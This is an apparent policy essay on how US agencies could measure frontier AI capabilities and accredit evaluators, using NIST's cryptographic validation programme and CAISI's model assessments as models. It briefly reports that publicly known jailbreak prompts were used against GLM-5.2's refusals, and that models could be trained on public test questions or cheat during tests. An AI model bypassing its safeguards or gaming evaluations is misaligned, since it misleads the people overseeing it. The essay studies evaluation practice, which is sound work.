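Regulators want to know whether a model has dangerous capabilities and adequate safeguards, but neither term defines a measurand, the specific quantity to be measured. The danger depends on who uses the model, what they could do without it and what defences they would meet. Whether safeguards are adequate depends on how much risk is acceptable, which no laboratory can measure. An evaluator could therefore follow a fixed procedure and report a small uncertainty without measuring what regulators want to know.

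Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures what its users think it measures. They have had to deal with this question because intelligence and personality, unlike mass, have no physical standard. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes using physical metrology for hardware, such as measuring the amount of computing, and borrowing more from psychology to test for behaviour such as scheming. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that existing AI benchmarks and audits often have weak construct validity, especially for abstract concepts such as deception.

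In the review by Bean and colleagues, about 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covered papers from academic conferences up to 2024, so it provides little evidence about the private tests that governments and developers use for dangerous capabilities. The percentages also depend on the judgement of expert reviewers, who did not always agree.

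A test score can be precise but have limited validity, as one chemistry test shows. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developer tested the model on WMDP-Chem, a public set of 408 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The developer fixed the version of the questions, the software and the wording of the prompt, so another laboratory could probably reproduce the score closely. With 408 questions, the standard error from the choice of questions cannot exceed 2.5 percentage points. But the developer acknowledges that the test does not assess whether the model would give hazardous help in a conversation.

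DualChem, the test that Scale AI developed with CAISI, raises a similar difficulty. Its makers told FedScoop that they wanted to study uplift, or how much a model helps people beyond what they already know, but the results they reported were mostly about the models' answers. Roughly 30 frontier models generally answered about 50% of the 600 questions correctly, and the best models reached about 67%. A model can answer correctly without helping anyone, for example if the user already knew the answer or could not carry out the next step.

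Measuring uplift more directly requires an experiment in which some people have the model's help and others do not. In November 2026 NIST asked for comments on its draft guidance about such studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" here stands for "super intelligence", not the system of units. President Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which explains the spelling "CAISSI".

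Even a large collection of tests may not isolate the ability a regulator cares about. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed results from a public leaderboard of language models. The statistical methods psychologists use to infer human abilities from test scores tended to pick up model size instead. Bigger models did better on nearly everything, so a supposed measure of one skill was largely a measure of size. If the same is true of chemistry tests, a high score might show that a model is large and generally able without showing that it is unusually useful for making weapons. Kearns did not study dangerous capabilities, so evaluators would need to check whether this happens there too.

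### What users need to know about a score

A possible reply to this objection is that a steel buyer can use a Rockwell hardness number without a theory of hardness, as long as experience shows which numbers go with parts that last. A score on a government AI test could be useful in the same way if regulators knew what it predicted.

To find out whether scores on the reference test predict how much help a model gives people, researchers could give several models the test and then run uplift studies on the same models. If the models with higher scores also gave more help, the score would be informative even without an agreed definition of "dangerous capability". The researchers would have to report how close the relationship was, because a precise score can still be a poor predictor.

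In an encouraging result from Kearns, a statistical model that treated size and ability separately predicted scores on tests left out of the analysis better than an existing method that did not. But these were predictions about other benchmarks, and harm is much harder to predict. A steel buyer eventually sees which parts break, but researchers running an uplift study can't let volunteers try to make a chemical weapon. They have to use harmless substitute tasks and then argue that the substitutes are similar enough to the real task.

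The reply is therefore convincing for a narrow claim, such as that one version of a model passed 60% of the tasks in one version of the government test, give or take 12 points. Other studies have to show that such a score means the model is dangerous, and the 12-point margin does not cover doubt about their evidence.

### Test scores and auditors' judgements

Evaluators also report findings that are harder to treat as measurements. In a safeguard test, they might send a model 500 harmful requests and count how many it answers, which is an ordinary count if the grading rule is clear. They might instead spend 40 hours looking for a way past the filters and find none. This result is a category, found or not found, and it means little unless the reader knows how skilled the searchers were and how long they tried. A reference for such tests would have to specify both.

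An audit of company practice is further from measurement than a test score is. An auditor may conclude that a developer followed its safety policy, or that its plan for handling an incident is sound. This classifies the company, but Possolo and colleagues caution that not every classification is a measurement. The auditor can easily check some points, such as whether the developer ran a required test before releasing a model, but has to judge whether the testing was thorough, and there is no calibrated standard of thoroughness to compare it with.

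Auditors can still say how confident they are. When NIST identified the plant in a reference material as *Ginkgo biloba*, it rated its confidence on a four-level scale from "Ambiguous" to "Most Confident". NIST certifies an identity only at the highest level. An auditor could adopt a similar scale, but that would not make the auditor's conclusion traceable. NIST based its identification on the plant's DNA, which another laboratory can sequence again and compare with the same reference.

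A detailed checklist does not remove the difficulty either. Bean and colleagues gave expert reviewers a written set of questions about each benchmark. On the 46 papers that two reviewers assessed, their agreement averaged only about halfway between chance and perfect. Training might help auditors who read a developer's documents agree more often, but that consistency would not make their judgments traceable to a standard.

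An evaluator may well be hired to test a model and audit its developer at the same time. A rule like NVLAP's on unaccredited data could then require the report to present the traceable scores separately from the auditors' conclusions.

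## What have accredited laboratories shown in testing software?

Private laboratories accredited by NVLAP already test software for two government programmes, one for voting machines and one for cryptographic modules, which are the software libraries and chips that encrypt data, sign documents and generate secret keys. In both programmes, as in AI evaluation, the vendor may change the product soon after the test.

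### How a cryptographic module gets a certificate

NIST and the Canadian government announced the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) in 1995. Before then, each government office had to judge encryption products for itself, with no standard requirements, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025). US federal agencies that need cryptography must now use a validated module. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* explains that the programme treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted. This gives vendors a strong reason to pay for testing.

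The requirements come from Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-3, which took effect in September 2019. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* explains that FIPS 140-3 relies on two international standards, one for the requirements and one for the tests. The requirements cover 11 areas at four levels of security. For each requirement, the test standard gives a statement that must be true of the module, the evidence the vendor must supply, and the steps the tester must carry out. For example, a module must be able to erase its secret keys. The vendor documents how the module does this, and the tester follows set steps to confirm it.

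The vendor hires a laboratory that meets the requirements in the handbook NIST (2022) published for this field. The laboratory does part of its work through a NIST server, the Automated Cryptographic Validation Test System. The server generates test inputs for the algorithms in the module, and the laboratory runs the inputs through the module and returns the outputs. According to a Department of Commerce record, the server then checks whether the outputs are correct.

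Many algorithms have only one correct output for each input. SHA-256, a standard method of computing a digital fingerprint, turns the letters "abc" into a string of 64 characters that begins "ba7816bf", and a module that gets even one character wrong fails the test.

NIST runs two versions of the server. Anyone can practise on the demonstration version, but according to NIST's *Accessing the ACVTS*, only accredited laboratories can use the production version. Only the production version can create the certificates that a module needs for its algorithms. The code that generates the inputs and checks the answers is public.

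NIST does not run the inputs through the module, so a dishonest vendor could compute the answers with someone else's library and the server could not detect it. The programme depends on the laboratory to ensure that the answers come from the right module.

The laboratory then sends its report to the government and pays a review fee. Reviewers send back comments, which the laboratory and the vendor have to resolve. The programme then issues a certificate, which normally remains active for five years.

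The Go Cryptographic Module, a library for programs written in Go, shows how narrow a certificate is. The certificate NIST issued for it in November 2026 is valid only when the module runs in its approved mode, and it gives no assurance about the security of keys that come from outside the module. Certificates also apply only to particular versions. Geomys, the company that maintains the module, reported in *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026) that version 1.0.0 had its certificate while certification of version 1.26.0 was still pending.

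### How long the review takes

The two Go submissions show roughly how long recent waits have been. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, a daily record of the government's review list, shows the module on the list from 20 May 2025. Version 1.0.0 received its certificate about 11 months later, in late April 2026. It had waited 200 days for a review to begin. The second submission appeared on 22 April 2026 and left the list in mid-November, just under seven months later.

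These figures exclude the time the module spent at the laboratory. The whole process took longer for OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet uses. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, dates the release of OpenSSL 3.5 to April 2025 and its certificate to November 2026, about 19 months later.

The programme has had long queues for years. atsec's *Recent and Upcoming Changes in the CMVP* (2020), a newsletter from an accredited laboratory, put the queue at about nine months. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* reported that only 19 modules had completed validation under FIPS 140-3 by February 2024, although the government had begun reviewing modules under that standard in 2022.

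NIST and its Canadian partner responded by issuing interim certificates for modules submitted before 2024. The certificates are valid for two years instead of five, and atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* attributes the shorter period to a less rigorous review. NIST says the interim certificates greatly sped up processing, and atsec described the queue as much improved. But Lawlor (2025), in slides from a testing firm, said they had not significantly shortened waiting times. Lawlor estimated that the whole programme had about 15 staff and counted 236 modules under government review.

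Lawlor also reported a plan to clear the queue by mid-2026. On 26 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* still had 181 modules, but only 13 of the 173 it named were waiting for a review to begin. About 50 were back with laboratories, which had to answer reviewers' comments. More government reviewers would therefore remove only part of the delay. NIST is also trying to automate more of the process, and atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026* describes a demonstration server for validating whole modules.

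### What happens after a change

When a vendor changes a validated module, the amount of new testing depends on the change. The 2025 manual lists 12 kinds of submission, of which a full submission is the most demanding. Changes such as a new operating environment, a new brand name, or an edit that does not affect security have separate routes.

atsec's *Zen or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance* explains how this worked under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. If a vendor changed more than 30% of the security-relevant parts of a module, the programme treated it as a new module. For a smaller change, the laboratory submitted a new report, and the vendor could receive a new five-year certificate.

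A vendor that fixed a publicly listed vulnerability could use a faster route. The laboratory checked that the fix had not broken anything else, NIST waived its fee, and the programme updated the existing certificate without extending it. Without this route, customers might have had to choose between a certified version with a known vulnerability and a fixed version without a certificate. FIPS 140-3 also has a route for known vulnerabilities.

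Software is tested in particular operating environments, so a customer who runs the same code in a different one is using an untested configuration. Hurst notes that another company may put its own name on the validated version of OpenSSL without repeating the tests, provided it leaves the module unchanged. To add a new tested environment, such as a different operating system, the company needs a separate submission.

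Customers might not use the configuration that the laboratory tested. In 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), a sales engineer estimates that over 90% of customers who buy one type of certified security hardware switch off the certified mode. This is one person's estimate, but it shows why a certificate should describe the tested settings. The same would apply to an AI model tested with filters that some customers can turn off.

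The 30% rule would be hard to adapt to AI. A reviewer can compare two versions of a library line by line, but further training can change a model's behaviour in ways that this kind of comparison would not reveal.

### The September 2026 deadline

The move from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3 tested whether the programme could replace a large number of certificates by a fixed date. NIST scheduled every remaining FIPS 140-2 certificate to move to a "Historical" list after 21 September 2026, and *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reported the change on the day. Agencies could keep using the affected modules in existing systems but not in new ones, although the modules were no less secure than before.

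Many replacements were not ready. FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, counted 285 modules under review in July and 234 still in laboratories. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process* gives a total of 205 for mid-August, so the queue may have shrunk quickly, or FedRAMP may have counted more broadly.

FedRAMP gave cloud companies three options if their new module did not yet have a certificate. They could switch to a different module that had one, keep the old module, or install the new one before it was certified. A company that chose either of the last two had to record the choice as an open vulnerability. FedRAMP said it "cannot and will not help you make a decision here". Companies could continue operating, but they had to take responsibility for a risk that the backlog had created.

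Delay also slows the adoption of better security. Agencies are under pressure to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Hurst found that only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered either of two main post-quantum algorithms by December 2026, although browsers already used this kind of cryptography. An organisation could therefore face a deadline for adopting the new algorithms but have no suitable certified product.

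### Voting machines

Under the Help America Vote Act of 2002, NIST evaluates laboratories to test voting systems, using NVLAP accreditation, and recommends those it considers competent. The Election Assistance Commission votes on whether to accredit them. The Commission can accredit a laboratory that NIST has not recommended, but it has to publish its reasons.

In the early 2020s only two laboratories, Pro V&V in Alabama and SLI Compliance in Colorado, held the Commission's accreditation. Losing either one could seriously delay testing, and manufacturers have little choice of tester. Because frontier AI also has few developers, a scheme for accrediting AI evaluators could end up with similarly few laboratories.

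The manufacturer pays an accredited laboratory to test a system against federal guidelines, and the Commission decides whether to certify that version. A modified system normally has to be tested again, but the Commission exempts very small changes, which it calls "de minimis", and it extended the exemption to software in 2019. An accredited laboratory still reviews each of these changes, and the Commission has to approve it. The federal guidelines are voluntary, but some states require federal certification or testing by an accredited laboratory.

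### The ROCA flaw

In October 2017, a team led by researchers at Masaryk University disclosed a serious flaw, known as ROCA, in a software library that Infineon supplied with its security chips. The flaw affected identity cards, laptops and security keys, and Estonia suspended the digital certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards. Some of the affected products had FIPS certificates, as 808bits points out.

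The flaw concerned RSA, a widely used method of encryption and signing. An RSA public key contains a number N, which is the product of two secret prime numbers, p and q. Anyone who can work out p and q from N can read the owner's encrypted messages or forge the owner's signature. The primes therefore have to be very hard to guess. Infineon's library generated them with a shortcut:

p = k × M + (65537<sup>a</sup> mod M)

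Here M is a fixed number, the product of many small primes, while k and a vary from key to key. "Mod M" means the remainder after dividing by M. The shortcut made key generation faster but ruled out nearly all the primes the library could have chosen. The researchers estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key, a common type, would take at most about 140 years on one processor. An attacker who rented a thousand processors could do it in under two months.

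It was easy to detect the flaw once somebody knew the pattern. If q has the same form as p, with b in place of a, then

N mod M = 65537<sup>a+b</sup> mod M

An ordinary RSA key almost never satisfies this equation for any power of 65537, so anyone could identify a weak key pair from its public key.

The FIPS algorithm tests checked whether a module's outputs were correct, and Infineon's were. The numbers it generated as primes were prime, and its keys encrypted and signed properly. To find the flaw, a laboratory would have had to analyse the shortcut mathematically or look for patterns across many keys, and the FIPS test methods did not require either.

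Many of the chips also had certificates under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security. Common Criteria evaluators do look for weaknesses, so the failure counts more heavily against that scheme. But Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, which certified many of Infineon's chips, routinely stated in its reports that it had not rated the strength of the cryptographic algorithms.

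Complying with a test requirement can introduce a flaw. 808bits describes a certified YubiKey, a small device for logging in securely, that was weaker than the consumer model. FIPS requires a module to test itself at startup, and data left over from these tests made some of the YubiKey's first random numbers partly predictable.

### Where AI evaluation differs

SHA-256 has a complete written definition, so a program can compute the correct output for any input. NIST can therefore generate as many new test questions with known answers as it likes, and it can also publish its server's code. A vendor that practises on the demonstration server until its module gives the right answers has usually just fixed the module's errors.

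Practice would affect an AI test differently, because a developer with access to the questions could train a model to answer them, or to refuse them, without changing how it behaves on other questions. The government would have to keep many questions secret, and experts would have to write new ones. Individual tasks can have clear right answers, for example when the test checks whether a model copied a secret file from a practice computer. But no specification defines what a frontier model should do in every situation, whereas the definition of SHA-256 determines the correct output for every input.

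Searching for ROCA would have been more like AI evaluation, because nobody could have given the laboratories a list of every possible weakness. AI evaluators face the same difficulty when they search for ways past a model's safeguards, so a government scheme would need to pay for open-ended investigation as well as fixed tests.

The test server is easier to adapt. CAISI could hold the tasks, grade the answers and give access only to accredited evaluators. Each evaluator would run the tasks on the developer's model and send back the answers. As in cryptography, the server could not verify which model had produced them, so the evaluator would have to check that it was testing the right version with the right settings. The certificate could state the version and settings tested.

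An AI programme would most need to speed up the review of laboratory reports. The second Go submission spent seven months under review, and a developer could easily replace a model in that time. An automated server could return scores much sooner, but somebody would still have to check how the evaluator obtained them. The government could publish the server's scores at once, marked as provisional, and review the evaluator's report afterwards. Like the interim certificates for cryptographic modules, provisional scores would give users an answer sooner but with less assurance.

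## What could serve as the government reference test?

A laboratory that tests cryptographic modules can download questions from a NIST server, which can check the answers. AI evaluators have no such server. Several NIST projects might become a reference, including CAISI's tests of frontier models, a new programme that tests models on withheld data, and draft guidance on how to evaluate AI. Two of CAISI's tests, one public and one secret, come closest, but each lacks something the other has.

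### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the government had also renegotiated the older agreements.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

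CAISI has published detailed results for only a few models. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out a new executive order. The assessments NIST has listed since then evaluate Chinese models and include American models for comparison.

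### One evaluation in numbers

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows what a government measurement of a model currently looks like. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI gave it nine capability tests. The table compares its results on six of them with those of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Scores are percentages with standard errors.

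| Test | Access | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks from 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Public | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: 285 hacking challenges | Public | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench: rewriting software tools in another programming language | Secret | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: 489 real software problems | Public | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
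| GPQA-Diamond: difficult science questions | Public | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025: 30 school mathematics problems | Public | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 99.5 ± 0.5 |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. The choice of test greatly affects how models compare. The two models in the table are 38 points apart on PortBench, but their scores on the science questions are not clearly different.

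CAISI describes its harness in some detail. For most tool-use tasks, it ran the standard agent in Inspect, a toolkit from the UK AI Security Institute. The agent is a simple loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and tries again. Each hacking challenge had a budget of one million weighted tokens. Tokens are the chunks of text a model reads and writes, and CAISI gave much more weight to those the model wrote. Before relying on its setup, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, much as a mass laboratory weighs a check weight.

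The safeguard results were harder to reduce to one number. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known prompts for getting past refusals. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack without the malicious wording. Whoever designs a reference test of safeguards would have to specify which of these kinds of request it covers.

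### What the stated uncertainty leaves out

CAISI's figure of 2.9 points for the 285 hacking challenges matches the usual formula for the standard error, so it covers the choice of tasks but not differences between harnesses. CAISI's report shows that these differences can be larger. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, which tells the model how to lay out its answer. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower, although the stated standard errors were only about one point. CAISI also notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, agents and token budgets.

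Even CAISI's figure for a model can change. Two weeks after the GLM-5.2 report gave the model 21.4% on ExploitBench, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave it 24%. If the second score was as precise as the first, the gap is about twice its standard error, so chance could just about explain it. A change in settings could also explain it.

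However, an uncertainty of 2.9 points is probably too generous for comparing laboratories, because an outside evaluator that ran the same 285 challenges would face no uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Suppose the evaluator still claimed the same uncertainty as CAISI, and an organiser scored it with the E<sub>n</sub> formula that calibration laboratories use. Doubling 2.9 gives 5.8 points for each side, or 8.2 combined, so the evaluator could score eight points below CAISI on identical tasks and still pass. CAISI would need to publish separately how much a score varies when it repeats the same tasks.

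### A scale made from many tests

CAISI also combines its tests into a single scale, which might seem a better candidate for a national standard than any one test. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, using a statistical model related to, but simpler than, the one in NIST AI 800-3. A model that scores 400 points higher than another on this scale has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

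CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, and scored it at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, each ±28 points at 95% confidence. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it about 93% of the time.

CAISI can maintain such a scale as tests are retired. It still includes results from older tests that it no longer features, and results from models tested on both old and new tests link the two. But the values depend on everything in the calculation. CAISI used 16 benchmarks for its May chart and 15 for its July chart, and any such change can change a model's value even if the model stays the same. Each value would therefore need a version and a date, like the consensus value of the kilogram. An outside laboratory also could not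 rebuild the scale, because some of the tasks are secret.

### Testing on withheld data

In July 2026 another part of NIST, its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes a "sequestered testbed", in which NIST withholds the test data so that developers cannot train on it. The first three tasks ask models to analyse images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. None concerns the dangerous abilities that frontier evaluators look for.

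Taking part is voluntary. An organisation can contribute data and a task, and NIST will measure leading models on them. A developer can instead submit a model and see how it compares with others on the same data and metrics. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) says NIST will make the results public. ExecutiveGov reported that the programme's first phase would take only a very limited number of additional tests and models.

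AITE shows that NIST can hold secret test data. In AITE, though, NIST does the measuring itself and compares models. An accreditation scheme would have to compare laboratories, so several laboratories would need to be able to measure the same thing.

### Guidance on how to test

NVLAP accredits laboratories to follow written methods, and most of the candidate methods for AI evaluation are drafts. The most relevant is NIST AI 800-2, which covers how to choose an automated benchmark, run it and report the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists outside evaluators among its intended readers. CAISI released AI 800-2 as an initial public draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The draft describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary, and they do not cover open-ended attempts to get past a model's safeguards. CAISI plans guidance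 on other kinds of evaluation, and its draft on uplift studies is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

NIST AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is of little help with a common reference because it is a method for designing customised assessments. The initial draft, released in August 2026, sets out four stages for designing an assessment made up of several "events", like an athletics competition. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, and NIST asked how it should define those four words, among other things, in a comment period that closed on 6 October. A hospital could use the method to build a test that suits its own patients, but two evaluators who each built their own test would find it harder to compare results.

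NIST has also worked on a formal standard for AI testing, and in 2025 it released an outline for comment. NIST calls this a "zero draft", a first text that it offers to a private standards body to revise and adopt. A finished standard would probably matter more to NVLAP than the other two drafts, because a standards body would be responsible for it.

An accreditation body could eventually assess evaluators against any of these documents, but they describe good practice and do not supply a set of tasks with known scores.

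### The classified benchmark

A classified government benchmark would have more official weight than the other candidates, but outsiders cannot see it. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which requires a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of AI models, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners.

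In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No qualified outsider is involved who could catch a mistake. The wider framework for testing models is also secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised it in August 2026 without releasing it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in November the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them.

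### Which needs do the candidates meet?

A reference standard needs a defined measurand, an assigned value with an uncertainty, a custodian, reasonable stability, and some way for others to compare their measurements with it.

| Need | CTF-Archive-Diamond | PortBench | AITE | Classified benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined measurand | Yes | Yes, but only a summary is public | Yes, for image analysis | Not in public |
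| Value with uncertainty | Partly: harness effects are missing | Partly: harness effects are missing | NIST plans to publish results | Not in public |
| Custodian | CAISI | CAISI | NIST's testing division | NSA |
| Stability | Weak: developers can train on it | Better, while the tasks stay secret | Better, while the data stay secret | Unknown |
| Comparison by outside laboratories | Yes | No | No: NIST runs the tests | Only with government clearance |

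CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges that CAISI developed, could already be used for a modest comparison, because the tasks, the agent and the token budget are known. The assigned value would be a particular model's score on the test. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so an evaluator could run the challenges on the same version and compare its result with CAISI's 39.3%.

CAISI is a less secure custodian than the table suggests. Federal law makes NIST responsible for keeping the national standards of measurement, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that CAISI's responsibilities are not written into law. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* carried an Associated Press report that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Laboratories can trust that politics doesn't affect NIST's kilogram, and they would need similar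 confidence in an AI test that could delay an American company's product or embarrass a Chinese company.

### Public tests and secret tests

PortBench and the hacking challenges are small examples of the conflict over secrecy. Any evaluator can run the hacking challenges, but a developer can also train its model on them to get a better score. Developers cannot easily train on PortBench, but outside evaluators cannot use it to check their work.

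The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show why CAISI wants secret tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then two months old. CAISI's results put it about eight months behind the leading American models. It was one point behind Opus 4.6 on the public GPQA-Diamond science questions, but 16 points behind on PortBench. On the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, it was 17 points behind on the "semi-private" questions, which only a few outsiders may have seen.

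This does not prove that DeepSeek trained its model on the public questions. The model was also about 14 points behind on the public hacking challenges, for which DeepSeek had not reported results. Developers may publish only the results of tests on which their models do well. CAISI guarded against such selective reporting by committing to its list of tests before it saw the results, which works for both public and secret tests.

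Withholding some of the questions would make it easier to tell the two explanations apart. Suppose CAISI wrote 600 tasks to one specification, divided them at random, and published half. If a model passed 70% of the public tasks and 55% of the secret ones, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 300 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 300) ≈ 0.039, or 3.9 points

The gap of 15 points is nearly four times that, so it would probably come from training on the public tasks, not from the random division. Outside evaluators could use the public half to compare their harnesses with CAISI's. CAISI would run the secret half itself and publish the gap. Because both halves follow the same specification, a comparison on the public half would also give some evidence about the secret half, at least for models whose gap was small.

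### Sharing a test without giving it away

A government test server, like the one NIST runs for cryptography, would let accredited evaluators use tasks without publishing them. But the tasks have to reach the model, and most frontier models run on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on servers it had set up itself, so it didn't have to send Z.ai any tasks. It tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. A developer could agree not to keep or study the tasks it receives this way, but the government would have to trust the developer or find a way to check.

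CAISI is looking into technical ways around this. In March 2026 it signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for computing on data the user is not allowed to see. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the aim is to evaluate AI systems even when the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. In one such arrangement, the developer would load its model into a locked computing environment, and CAISI would load its questions. The environment would release only a result that both had agreed to in advance, so the developer would never see the questions and CAISI would never hold the model.

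The agreement is for research, so it does not yet give evaluators a service they can use. Also, if a locked environment releases only the score, nobody can read the transcripts to find out whether the model cheated or whether a broken tool made it fail. The parties could allow a few approved reviewers to read them, but that would bring back some of the risk of a leak.

For the classified benchmark, Liu suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict work for other clients, so they would not depend on developers' money. Liu acknowledges that another assessor would add time and expense.

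Such a centre could catch errors in the classified benchmark, but that would not connect the published results of METR or Apollo Research to the benchmark. If the government were willing, the centre could also run the benchmark and a public test on the same set of models, then publish only how closely the two sets of scores agreed. Evaluators without clearance would then know roughly how well a public score predicts the classified one.

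### Do adequate tests exist?

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, doubts that the government has a suitable reference test. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Hadfield argues that Congress should license private verifiers instead of paying CAISI to run the tests "because the tests don't exist yet." Researchers can learn a great deal by attacking a model, but they cannot say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. They will also need new methods as models become more capable. Groups such as METR and Apollo Research currently depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Hadfield expects licensing to bring investment and talent into the field.

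Hadfield helped develop the idea of licensed verifiers and so has a stake in the argument, but the point about safety is sound. No score in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 establishes that a model is safe. The report does contain usable tests of narrower abilities, and a reference test only has to measure one of those well.

A common reference test would also be more useful if verifiers used competing methods. In the bill that Hadfield supports, CAISI would lead in setting the level of acceptable risk, and private verifiers would judge models against it. If one verifier found a model acceptable and another did not, CAISI would need to know whether they disagreed about the model or had just used different tests. Having all verifiers run some of the same tasks would help CAISI find out.

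An official test might lead verifiers to perfect their scores on the government's tasks and stop looking for new problems, especially if their licences depended on those scores.

A public tier of standard evaluations would be a compromise in which every evaluator runs a small common set of tests and whatever others it chooses. It would fit Liu's view that the public should not have to take the government's findings on faith, although Liu's proposals concern outside assessors and published criteria for the government's partners. The common set need not be expensive. At the prices CAISI lists for DeepSeek V4 Pro, one attempt at each of the 285 hacking challenges would cost at most about $2,000, even if the model used its whole budget every time.

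Hacking is probably the best subject to start with. Practice challenges are already public, and a program can check whether a model has solved one. In biology and chemistry, the questions may be hazardous, and CAISI keeps its test of sensitive biological requests private. A public tier in those fields would have to use milder substitute questions, and CAISI would first have to show that scores on the substitutes predict scores on the real ones.

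## How could evaluators be checked against the reference?

Calibration laboratories have to pass proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same item to several laboratories in turn without telling them the reference value. The item has to be stable, because a weight scratched in transit would make the later laboratories' results look wrong.

Guerrieri and colleagues write that NVLAP accepts tests from several kinds of organiser, including NIST's own technical divisions and providers accredited to ISO/IEC 17043, the international standard for proficiency testing. Each laboratory must plan its tests for the next three years and record how it dealt with any unsatisfactory result. CAISI is part of NIST, so it could plausibly organise tests for AI evaluators under similar rules.

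### Scoring an evaluator

An organiser could score AI evaluators with NVLAP's E<sub>n</sub> formula, which divides the difference between an evaluator's result and the reference value by their combined uncertainty. A score between −1 and 1 is a pass.

Suppose CAISI finds that a model completes 62% of a set of hacking tasks, give or take 5 points. An outside evaluator runs the same tasks on the same model and reports 52%, give or take 7. Its score is

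(52 − 62) / √(7² + 5²) = −10 / 8.6 = −1.16

and it fails. If the evaluator had claimed an uncertainty of 10 points, it would have scored −0.89 and passed with the same result. Any claim above about 8.7 points would have been enough.

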